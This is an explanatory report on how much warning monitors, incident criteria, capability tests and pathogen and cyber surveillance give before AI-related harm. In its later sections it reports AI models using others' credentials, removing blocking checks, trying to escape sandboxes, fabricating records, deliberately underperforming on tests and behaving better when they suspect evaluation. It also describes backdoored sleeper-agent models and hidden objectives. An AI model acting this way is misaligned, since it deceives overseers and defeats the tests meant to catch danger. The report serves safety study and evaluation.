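Assessing alarms takes longer when most of them are false, which is likely when harmful events are rare. Suppose one agent run in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful runs and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so 95 of its 10,094 alarms would be real, or about 1 in 106.

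| Monitor | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 95% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless runs | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| Flags 100% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless runs | 100 | 9,999 | 1 in 101 |
| Flags 95% of harmful runs and 0.01% of harmless runs | 95 | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

Cutting false positives greatly raises the share of alarms that are real, while making the monitor more sensitive hardly affects it. With the original monitor, a flagged run is 94 times as likely to be harmful as a run picked at random, but that does not justify assuming that the run is harmful.

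If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking all the alarms from the first monitor would take about 1,680 hours, or about five months for two full-time analysts. An alarm that sounded in time can still be waiting in the queue when the critical detection point passes. Staff may also come to expect false alarms and check less carefully.

A second, independent check with the same error rates would leave about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones, but the two checks together would miss ten harmful runs instead of five. Independence is also hard to arrange, because two monitors that read the same record of a run may well make the same mistakes.

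A company could skip the checking and have the monitor stop every run it flags. This removes the delay but stops about 105 harmless runs for each harmful one. That may be acceptable for coding tasks that can restart an hour later, but not for a system that patients depend on. The choice also requires a reliable sensitivity figure, and there may be too few known examples of a hidden flaw to measure one.

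### Criteria for AI incidents

In July 2025, AI developers and governments had not agreed on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or what the best warning signs would be, according to the RAND Corporation report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). Detection depended on tests before release and on developers monitoring their own systems, with little independent checking. Models with public weights were even harder to monitor, because anyone can change and run them unobserved. The companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and a set of criteria for detecting it.

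Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed one set of such criteria in a warning scale they published for the Institute for Security and Technology in February 2026.

| Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
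| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

The move from level 3 to level 4 matters most for response. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma distinguishes the two levels by whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at level 3, but that ability may start to break down at level 4. A government that waited for level 4 before acting might therefore have no time left to respond. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that systems may already be in use at scale by then, and that AI systems work faster than people can respond. They also expect some dangers to arise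 in ways that nobody has foreseen.

The levels have no timings, so a government cannot use them to estimate how long it would have between one level and the next. They can also be hard to apply. For example, strategic concealment in a laboratory experiment belongs at level 1 because of where it happened and at level 4 because of what the system did. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven of their indicators have appeared in real use as well as in research, which would seem to rule out levels 0 and 1, but they do not say what the current level is.

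The scale is based on expert judgement. Its designers drew on four closed-door discussions, interviews with researchers and two crisis exercises. Verma says they looked closely at how incidents unfold. However, the exercises tested how well policymakers understood loss of control, not whether different people would assign an incident to the same level.

### A test on ten real incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, and tries them on real incidents. Assessors first ask whether an AI system was a cause and whether existing rules exclude the case, as they may for military uses. Three kinds of incident then go straight to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed: assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, removal of a model's weights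 from the developer's control, and loss of control by the developer. The other criteria cover links with earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage with effects in other countries, and near misses.

Gomez and colleagues applied these steps to ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert that shares information or offers support, and three to no international response. The criteria worked best when an incident had a clear beginning, severe harm and an obvious role for AI, as in a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used a coding assistant. They also led to an alert in a case where outside researchers had entered the exposed database of a platform for AI agents in under three minutes. The exposure had done little damage, but it revealed a weakness that could have done much more.

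Gradual harms were harder to assess. In one case, thousands of people used the Grok chatbot to make sexualised images without the subjects' consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. No single image would have met the severity threshold, so the assessors treated the images as one cluster and escalated the case. However, Gomez and colleagues report that the cluster did not reach the required level in any category of harm on their written scale. The decision to escalate therefore depended partly on the assessors' view of how serious the total harm was.

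They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. They chose the ten incidents to cover the most serious kinds of risk, so the exercise tested whether the criteria miss important cases, but not how often the criteria would send trivial incidents to international officials.

Some warnings are missed because the law doesn't require companies to report them. According to Gomez and colleagues, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, usually require a report only after harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, a company must report the loss of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may know at once that the weights are gone but never see what somebody later does with them. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before any harm occurs if the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm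 is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. International health rules already do this for smallpox by requiring notification of even a single case.

For harms with no clear beginning, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in how often they occur. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because some users will always show these risk factors, an alarm could be useful if it were triggered by a rise in their share. It would need agreed definitions and a reliable baseline, and the developers who hold most of the data have the least incentive to report it.

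None of the eight criteria measures how long an incident went unnoticed. Gomez and colleagues considered such a criterion but left it out because detection time depends on the monitoring rather than the incident. Two equally severe incidents can therefore get the same classification even if one was discovered within an hour and the other after six months.

Reporting deadlines can have the same gap. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. It defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's national security case for the system, so the duty could apply before anyone is harmed. But because the 24 hours start at discovery, the operators of the flawed model, who discovered their problem at hour 6, could meet the deadline by reporting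 it at hour 30, which is 27 hours after the point of no return.

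## How much warning do tests give before an AI model is released?

Incident criteria and reporting deadlines apply only after something has gone wrong, but tests of a new model can give strategic warning earlier. In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators give the model tasks that would matter in a catastrophe, such as breaking into a practice computer network or answering questions that normally need a weapons expert, and measure how well it does.

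### The margin below the threshold

A developer that needs months to strengthen its safeguards gains little from learning that a model has already reached the capability threshold. It needs an alarm line some way below the threshold. The margin between the two has to cover all the progress that could happen before the safeguards are ready:

margin = pace of progress × (interval between tests + time to run a test + time to prepare safeguards)

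The margin has to cover the whole interval between tests because a model in training could cross the alarm line the day after a test. Suppose capability rises by one point a month, the developer tests every two months, each round of testing takes two weeks, and the safeguards take three months. The margin then has to be 5.5 points, so for a threshold of 10 the alarm line should be at 4.5.

If progress then doubles in speed, capability rises by those 5.5 points in 2.75 months. Testing can take 2.5 of those months, which leaves about a week for safeguard work that takes three months. If progress triples in speed, the model could pass the threshold before the developer sees another result.

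Such accelerations may already have happened. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate very uncertain and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Readers cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

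### How far results fall behind the truth

The margin formula assumes that a test always detects a model that has crossed the line. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, drop that assumption. They put all dangers on a single scale, *y*, and suppose that each test checks for danger at one level. An AI system's true level at time *t* is *y*ₜ, which nobody can observe. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test has found danger. Tests in this framework can miss a danger but never report one that isn't there, so ŷ is a lower bound on *y*ₜ.

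How close the estimate comes to the truth depends on *r*(*y*), the sensitivity of the tests at each level. The chance that the estimate is no higher than ŷ is

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to yₜ

The integral adds up all the sensitivity between the estimate and the truth. If sensitivity has the same value *k* everywhere, the chance that the tests have missed a system crossing a threshold *c* is

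P(missed) = exp(−k(yₜ − c))

When a system crosses the threshold, the chance that tests have not yet detected the crossing is 100%. That chance falls only as the system moves further past the threshold and undergoes more tests. Without a margin, even good tests therefore detect the crossing late.

Bova and colleagues compare two hypothetical testing programmes, one four times as sensitive as the other. They set the threshold at level 5 on a ten-point danger scale and assume that danger rises by one point per time step. They then repeat the calculation with tests that become very weak above level 6, as could happen if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests.

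| | More sensitive programme | Less sensitive programme |
|---|---|---|
| Average lag, same sensitivity throughout | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Chance of missing the crossing entirely | almost zero | just under 10% |
| Average lag, weak tests above level 6 | just under 0.5 steps | 1.27 steps |
| Chance of missing the crossing entirely | about 10% | about 40% |

The less sensitive programme's average lag seems to improve when its harder tests disappear, because the average includes only detected crossings and the slowest detections are now missed entirely. An evaluator who reported only the lag would make the programme look better when it had become much worse.

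Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 per point reproduce these figures. If the alarm line were one point below the threshold, the more sensitive programme would still have noticed nothing in 14% of cases by the time the system reached the threshold, and the less sensitive one in 61%. Reducing both figures to 5% would require margins of 1.5 and 6 points respectively. There are only five points below the threshold, so the less sensitive programme could not reach 5% however early its alarm line was set.

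### Where to spend a testing budget

Evaluators with limited money might test mainly for dangers just beyond what current systems seem able to do. Bova and colleagues find that these evaluators' estimate of AI capabilities would then fall steadily further behind the actual capabilities. Because the estimate is already too low, evaluators also aim the next tests too low.

If evaluators spend their whole budget on tests at the threshold, they see no upward trend as systems approach it, and may take the lack of evidence as a sign that the threshold is far away. They also learn too late if they set the threshold too high. The advice is to divide each period's budget between these tests and tests below the threshold, and to start early. Evaluators who start late have to do more work in less time, and know less about how fast the danger is growing.

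Competition between developers can cause tests to fail shortly after people have come to trust them most. In one simulation, generous early funding makes the estimates increasingly accurate, but funding then falls and a large error appears just past the threshold.

The numbers in these examples are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and could not derive sensitivities from them. Real tests also raise false alarms, and the most dangerous systems may combine several abilities that do not fit on one scale. The equations show how a testing programme fails, but a developer can't use them to calculate how many months of warning it has.

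### Rules that link a result to an action

A good estimate doesn't help if the developer explains it away. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to testing. They say that staff under a tight deadline dismiss a warning as a false positive and then work to justify the dismissal. A rule the developer adopted in advance makes this harder.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, describes rules that tie safeguards to capabilities. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the model if they are not ready. In his main example, the capability is advising a novice well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could release such a model only if determined users reliably failed to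 get this advice from it, and could even store it only if terrorists were very unlikely to be able to steal the weights.

People can accept the same commitment even if they disagree about when such a capability will arrive. Those who expect it soon also expect safeguards soon, while anyone who thinks it is decades away can expect to be paying for little more than tests.

Nobody can directly test whether a model enables novices to build and release a weapon, since that would mean asking them to do it. A laboratory study with a harmless substitute would be closer to a direct test, but is slow and expensive. Most evaluators therefore use tasks that are strictly easier than the real one, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably far from the threshold, but passing doesn't show whether a model is close to it. Karnofsky therefore suggests that developers act when a model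 seems near the threshold, without waiting for proof.

Many models now pass the easy tests, and developers have to interpret results that are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. One example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. According to the system card, Anthropic's account of the tests, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), teams used the model on difficult biology and chemistry-related projects. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's second biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what number would have changed that decision and doubts that this method would catch a sudden advance before release.

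Anthropic also decided that the model had not reached its threshold for speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read METR's report and Anthropic's policy and thought that "dramatic acceleration" had already arrived. The evidence was available in time for a decision, but the threshold was too loosely defined to settle whether the model had reached it.

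Karnofsky expected some of these difficulties. He wrote that tests will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability, and that voluntary commitments alone would not stop companies from racing for large commercial opportunities. He also meant the method mainly for risks where prevention is feasible. For harm that builds up over many small incidents, he thought it might be better to notice bad trends and react.

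### Warnings that came before release

Tests have given their clearest advance warning about cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, nearly four weeks before it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model would reach "Critical", the highest level on its scale of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company confirmed that level on 1 September, two days before the release began, and limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

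Astra scored clearly higher than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on two cyber tests, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI models. It scored 100% against Sol's 78.5% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, and 42.4% against 30.3% on the harder ExploitGym. The results did not surprise him, because in July OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. A warning before release can come after harm has already happened, because developers run their models for months before releasing them, including in the tests themselves.

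Cyber capability suits this kind of test because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Skills that depend on judgement are harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a METR exercise in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. This suggests models are still weak at such work, but experts had to judge the results, and they cannot read thousands of answers after every training run.

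Some tests look for bad behaviour instead of ability. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power and has them search its models for failures. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricating records without telling the user.

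### Large jumps between tests

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, shows how quickly an ability can appear, though it does not measure danger. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Anyone who tested the best available model every six months would have seen the score rise from almost zero to more than 60% between one test and the next. More frequent testing would have revealed the rise sooner, since the foundation measured 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July.

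The result also depends on how evaluators run the test. On the standard setup, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort they allowed. With a setup that used OpenAI's own features for keeping track of earlier work, it scored 99.9%. If this had been a danger test with an alarm threshold of 50%, the same model could have scored above or below it.

A low score may mean only that the evaluators did not get the model's best performance. Criminals or customers may later find a better setup and gain a capability the tests missed, without any new model to test. Karnofsky recommends giving experienced researchers the time and resources to get the strongest performance they can, which slows each round of testing.

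### Running out of hard tasks

METR measures a model by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

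At that pace, frontier models would have taken about 22 months to go from 110 minutes to 16 hours. At the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives for METR's plot, they would have taken little more than a year. METR added o3 to its public chart in April 2025. Thirteen months later, in May 2026, it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

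In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection of test tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer, up from 14. Long tasks are expensive because METR usually pays skilled people to attempt them. By November, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

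ExploitBench has reached its limit too, because Astra scored 100%. If Astra's successor is twice as good at attacking software, it will get the same score. Evaluators could tell from that score that the successor is at least as capable as Astra, but not how far it is from any higher threshold.

Each measurement also takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR does not measure every model, so its tests give no warning about some of them. For example, its chart listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

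Some errors may make models look more capable than they are. According to METR (2026), uncertainty about how long people need for its tasks may have inflated the 50% horizons of the best models. Correcting for this could reduce them by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. Horizons also vary by type of work, and in a METR note from January 2026 they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks.

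Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that forecasts based on such charts greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can complete in real research. If he is right, a test could raise the alarm long before the danger is real. That would leave more time to prepare, but repeated early alarms, like false ones, could make people less careful.

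### Models that recognise a test

A capability test gives a lower bound only if the model tries to do well. Bova and colleagues cite a late-2024 finding by Apollo Research that some models deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities. Tests of behaviour have a similar weakness, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025, measured how models' behaviour changes when they suspect they are being tested. The researchers trained OpenAI models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions for o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.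 But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, models took fewer covert actions if they suspected a test than if they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from recognising the tests.

Awareness of being tested seems to affect newer models' choices more often. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that 43% of its audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for test awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 means that evidence from inside the model connects the awareness to a particular choice it made. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates how these choices differed from what the model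 would otherwise have done. The 43% could include many harmless changes or a few that concealed serious misbehaviour.

A small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the line was included, while the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative.

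If evaluators see no misbehaviour in 300 independent test runs, they can be 95% confident that the model's rate of misbehaviour under test is below about 1%. But if the model misbehaves five times as often when it does not suspect a test, its rate in real use could be as high as about 5%.

The error sometimes goes the other way, however, so evaluators can't simply multiply by five. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. Infobae reports that the models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their output mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

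The success rate depended on what the models thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, 61.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. A developer that relied on this test would have overestimated the danger, although the match between test cases and real ones was approximate and six models are a small sample.

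The size of the gap also varies between models, so a correction that works for one may be badly wrong for another. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment that gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. They obeyed the rule more often when the prompt suggested that someone might monitor their answers, with average differences from about 5 to 50 percentage points. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found test awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the problem isn't confined to American developers.

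More realistic tests would help, but OpenAI found that a scenario that seemed real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Small inconsistencies can let models recognize even simulations built from real conversations. Evaluators therefore have to keep improving their tests just to maintain the same sensitivity.

### Behaviour that needs a trigger

These tests would miss the hidden flaw from the opening example even if the model did not detect that it was being tested. If one input in a million triggers the flaw, evaluators who tried 100,000 random inputs would have about a 10% chance of seeing it, and they would need about three million for a 95% chance. If somebody planted the flaw deliberately, as a *backdoor*, the trigger could be something that random inputs never contain.

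In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately trained models to behave badly only when the prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote either secure code or code with security holes, depending on the year given in the prompt. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made it look safer in tests without the trigger.

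In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic then used a simple classifier on models' internal activity to detect when they were about to misbehave. Given one harmful case and one harmless case, the classifier ranked the harmful one as more suspicious over 99% of the time. But it has nothing to detect unless the trigger is present, so it could give tactical warning as a monitor after release, yet might find nothing in tests before release. The researchers had also planted these backdoors themselves, and they cautioned that deception that arose naturally might look different inside a model.

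A *hidden loyalty* would be a secret tendency to serve one person, company or government. It might appear in any situation where that party's interests were at stake, rather than in response to a single trigger. The closest test of detection is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), which involved a hidden goal but not a loyalty. The researchers trained a model to please the automated scorers used in training, even when this made its answers worse for users. Four teams who did not know the goal investigated the model, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send it inputs and read its answers. Outside evaluators who test a model before release often have no more access than the fourth team had. Four teams and one model are too few to give a general detection rate.

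## Which AI threats leave little time between the first sign and serious harm?

A danger that gets past the tests may still be detected before the damage is complete. The time left to respond depends on the threat. An intruder can spread through a company's network in half an hour, while a new virus takes weeks to spread through a city. It also matters who sees the first sign, because some signs appear only on a company's own servers and others appear in public statistics.

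### Biological attacks before anyone falls ill

Preparing a biological attack can look like ordinary research. The computer scientist Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette in October 2026 that a model able to help with legitimate virology experiments can probably help with harmful ones too (*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). It may therefore be hard to tell from a single question whether the person asking it intends harm.

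A developer that runs the model on its own servers can track a user's questions over weeks and block anyone who keeps returning to dangerous subjects. Casper thinks that very few harmful actions would get past the best current monitors. But this monitoring doesn't cover open-weight models, whose weights are public. He estimates that open models are about six months behind closed ones. On that estimate, a developer that finds a dangerous new ability in its own model has about six months before people can use something similar unobserved.

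If nobody notices the attacker before the pathogen is released, the next sign is the disease itself. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), co-written by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, distinguishes two kinds of catastrophic pandemic by when that sign appears. A "Wildfire" pandemic is obviously lethal and spreads so fast that the workers who supply food, water, power and policing die or stay at home. A "Stealth" pandemic, which the paper describes as a fast-spreading equivalent of HIV, spreads just as widely but causes mild symptoms or none at first, and the serious illness comes years later.

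People would notice a Wildfire pandemic early but have very little time to respond. Gopal and colleagues point out that the Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days after it was first sequenced. The US government aims to make a new vaccine widely available within 130 days of sequencing, but even meeting that target would have been a month too late for those people. In the COVID-19 pandemic, developing vaccines and delivering them to a billion people took 586 days. An attacker could shorten the time further by releasing a pathogen in several travel hubs at once.

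In a Stealth pandemic, people fall ill at least a year after infection. That is long enough to look for a treatment, but only if the virus is detected before people fall ill. Otherwise, nobody has a reason to look for it until the first patients reach hospital, and by then most people may have caught it.

Both scenarios are speculative. Gopal and colleagues think either is extremely unlikely to arise naturally, but "disturbingly likely" to follow from a weapons programme or from scientists publishing the genetic sequence of a suitable virus. They also wrote in 2023 that deliberate misuse was not yet possible because too few viruses were publicly known to be capable of causing a pandemic.

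### How many people catch it before an alarm

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, simulated outbreaks person by person. Each infected person had some chance of entering a detection system, such as a hospital that tests its patients. The alarm came once enough of them had done so and the results were back. A short formula approximates the average number of cases by then:

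cases at the alarm ≈ k × Rᵍ / q

Here *k* is the number of detected cases that triggers the alarm, *R* is the number of people each case infects, *q* is the chance that the system tests an infected person, and *g* is the number of rounds of infection that pass before the result arrives. Suppose five hospital cases trigger the alarm, 5% of infected people go to hospital, each person infects 2.5 others and two rounds pass. The alarm then comes at about 625 cases, or about 1,560 if the result takes one more round. If only 0.5% of infected people go to hospital, the alarm comes at 6,250 cases even without the extra round. For a Stealth virus, *q* in hospitals is close to zero until the late illness begins, so hospital testing would find almost nothing before then.

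Liu and colleagues checked their simulation against the first COVID-19 cases reported in the 50 US states, and its predictions were off by just under a week on average. They then asked whether better surveillance would have found the virus sooner in Wuhan. The table compares their results with an estimate from the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses*, which describes software for detecting modified viruses in sewage.

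| How people find the virus | Infections by the time of the alarm |
|---|---|
| Actual discovery in Wuhan | About 3,400 |
| Routine testing of hospital patients, simulated | About 2,300 |
| Routine testing of sewage, simulated | About 4,600 |
| Weekly sequencing of sewage for engineered viruses, median estimate | 0.2% of the people monitored |

Hospital testing would have detected the Wuhan outbreak about three days sooner. Sewage testing would have been slower than the doctors, partly because each treatment area in Wuhan serves about 650,000 people, which dilutes the signal. It would have been faster than the doctors in areas of fewer than 480,000 people. Sewage testing also does better with diseases that put few people in hospital. It could have caught the polio outbreak at about half the size it had reached when it was found. The study's largest gain was for HIV/AIDS, which routine hospital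 testing could have found 110 weeks sooner.

In a treatment area the size of Wuhan's, 4,600 cases would be about 0.7% of the population, and 0.2% of the population would be 1,300 people. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's figure assumes a virus that enters sewage in the same quantities as the COVID-19 virus, and roughly $1.5 million a year spent on sequencing. In the slowest tenth of its simulations, at least 0.5% of people had caught the virus before the alarm.

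Even a percentage this small can still leave little time. SecureBio's *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* assumes that infections with the original COVID-19 virus doubled every three days. At that rate, infections would grow from 0.2% of the population to a quarter of it in about three weeks, or somewhat longer in practice, because the spread slows as fewer people remain to infect.

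Laboratory delays use up some of this time. The group behind the 0.2% estimate, now called SecureBio Detection, sequences sewage with several American universities. In March, SecureBio (2026) reported that its fastest result so far took seven days from sample to notification. It hopes to reach five days and, with much more money, three. If infections double every three days, shortening the delay from seven days to three would cut the number of infections at the time of the alarm by about 60%.

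Coverage is a bigger limit. According to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, the network was sampling sewage in twenty American cities in October 2025. The 0.2% applies only to people whose sewage is sampled, so an outbreak that began elsewhere could grow much larger before reaching a monitored city. The network has detected measles 21 times, and once found a single case among more than a million people. SecureBio cautions that these detections don't show how sensitive the method is, because nobody has counted the cases it missed.

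Detection also helps only if people believe the alarm. The software raised 14 alerts from 35 billion pairs of sequence fragments. Thirteen were false positives that staff could quickly dismiss, and the other was a harmless laboratory sequence derived from HIV. Liu and colleagues note that finding a new virus in sewage does not show whether it will make people ill. To learn this about a Stealth virus, doctors would have to find infected people and look for early signs of damage. Gopal and colleagues doubt that elected politicians would order costly restrictions when nobody is in hospital and the harm would come after they had left office.

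### Whether models help novices in a laboratory

All these estimates concern what happens after an attack has started. The best direct evidence on whether AI makes an attack more likely comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

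The models made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But with so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

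There were signs of a smaller benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the step. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people with AI thought it was less helpful at the end than they had near the beginning.

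This is evidence about *p*, the chance in the risk formula that an attack starts, and it suggests that models from mid-2025 did not raise that chance much for novices. It doesn't show that the chance was negligible, since about one novice in 17 succeeded overall, though with a stocked laboratory that an attacker would first have to obtain. It also doesn't cover later models or trained scientists. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Esvelt warned that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to find the information needed to cause a pandemic single-handedly. A trial of novices cannot test that forecast. Even a small *p* does not make detection faster when an attack does happen.

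### Automated cyberattacks

Cyberattacks happen every day, so the companies that investigate them can measure intervals that people can only simulate for pandemics. They publish separate figures for how fast attackers move, how long victims take to notice, and how long attackers and defenders take to react to a newly published security flaw.

| Interval | Length | Year of the data |
|---|---|---|
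| From the first compromised machine to the next | 29 minutes on average (48 minutes in 2024) | 2025 |
| From the start of an intrusion to its discovery | 11 days (median) | 2024 |
| From the release of a patch to the first known attack | 5 days on average (63 days in 2018–19) | 2023 |
| From notice of a flaw in an internet-facing device to a complete fix | 32 days (median) | 2024 |

The first figure comes from the security company CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*, the second and third from Google's Mandiant, and the fourth from Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*. The figures cover different customers and kinds of attack, so subtracting one from another would give only a rough answer.

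A security team that takes an hour to investigate an alert will usually find that the intruder has already reached a second machine. There is usually still time to prevent serious harm, because the attacker has yet to find something worth stealing or encrypting. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* suggests that this can take days. The median time between break-in and discovery was five days when victims first heard of the attack from the attackers, usually through a ransom note, ten days when victims discovered it themselves, and 26 days when an outsider such as the police told them. A company may therefore have several days to respond to a ransomware gang in its network, but may not know the gang is there.

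New software flaws leave even less time. In 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to fix most newly discovered flaws within two weeks if attackers were known to be using them. If attackers began on day five, an agency that met this deadline would be exposed for nine days, and a company that took the median 32 days to fix the flaw would be exposed for nearly four weeks. Of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant studied, attackers had used 97 before a patch existed.

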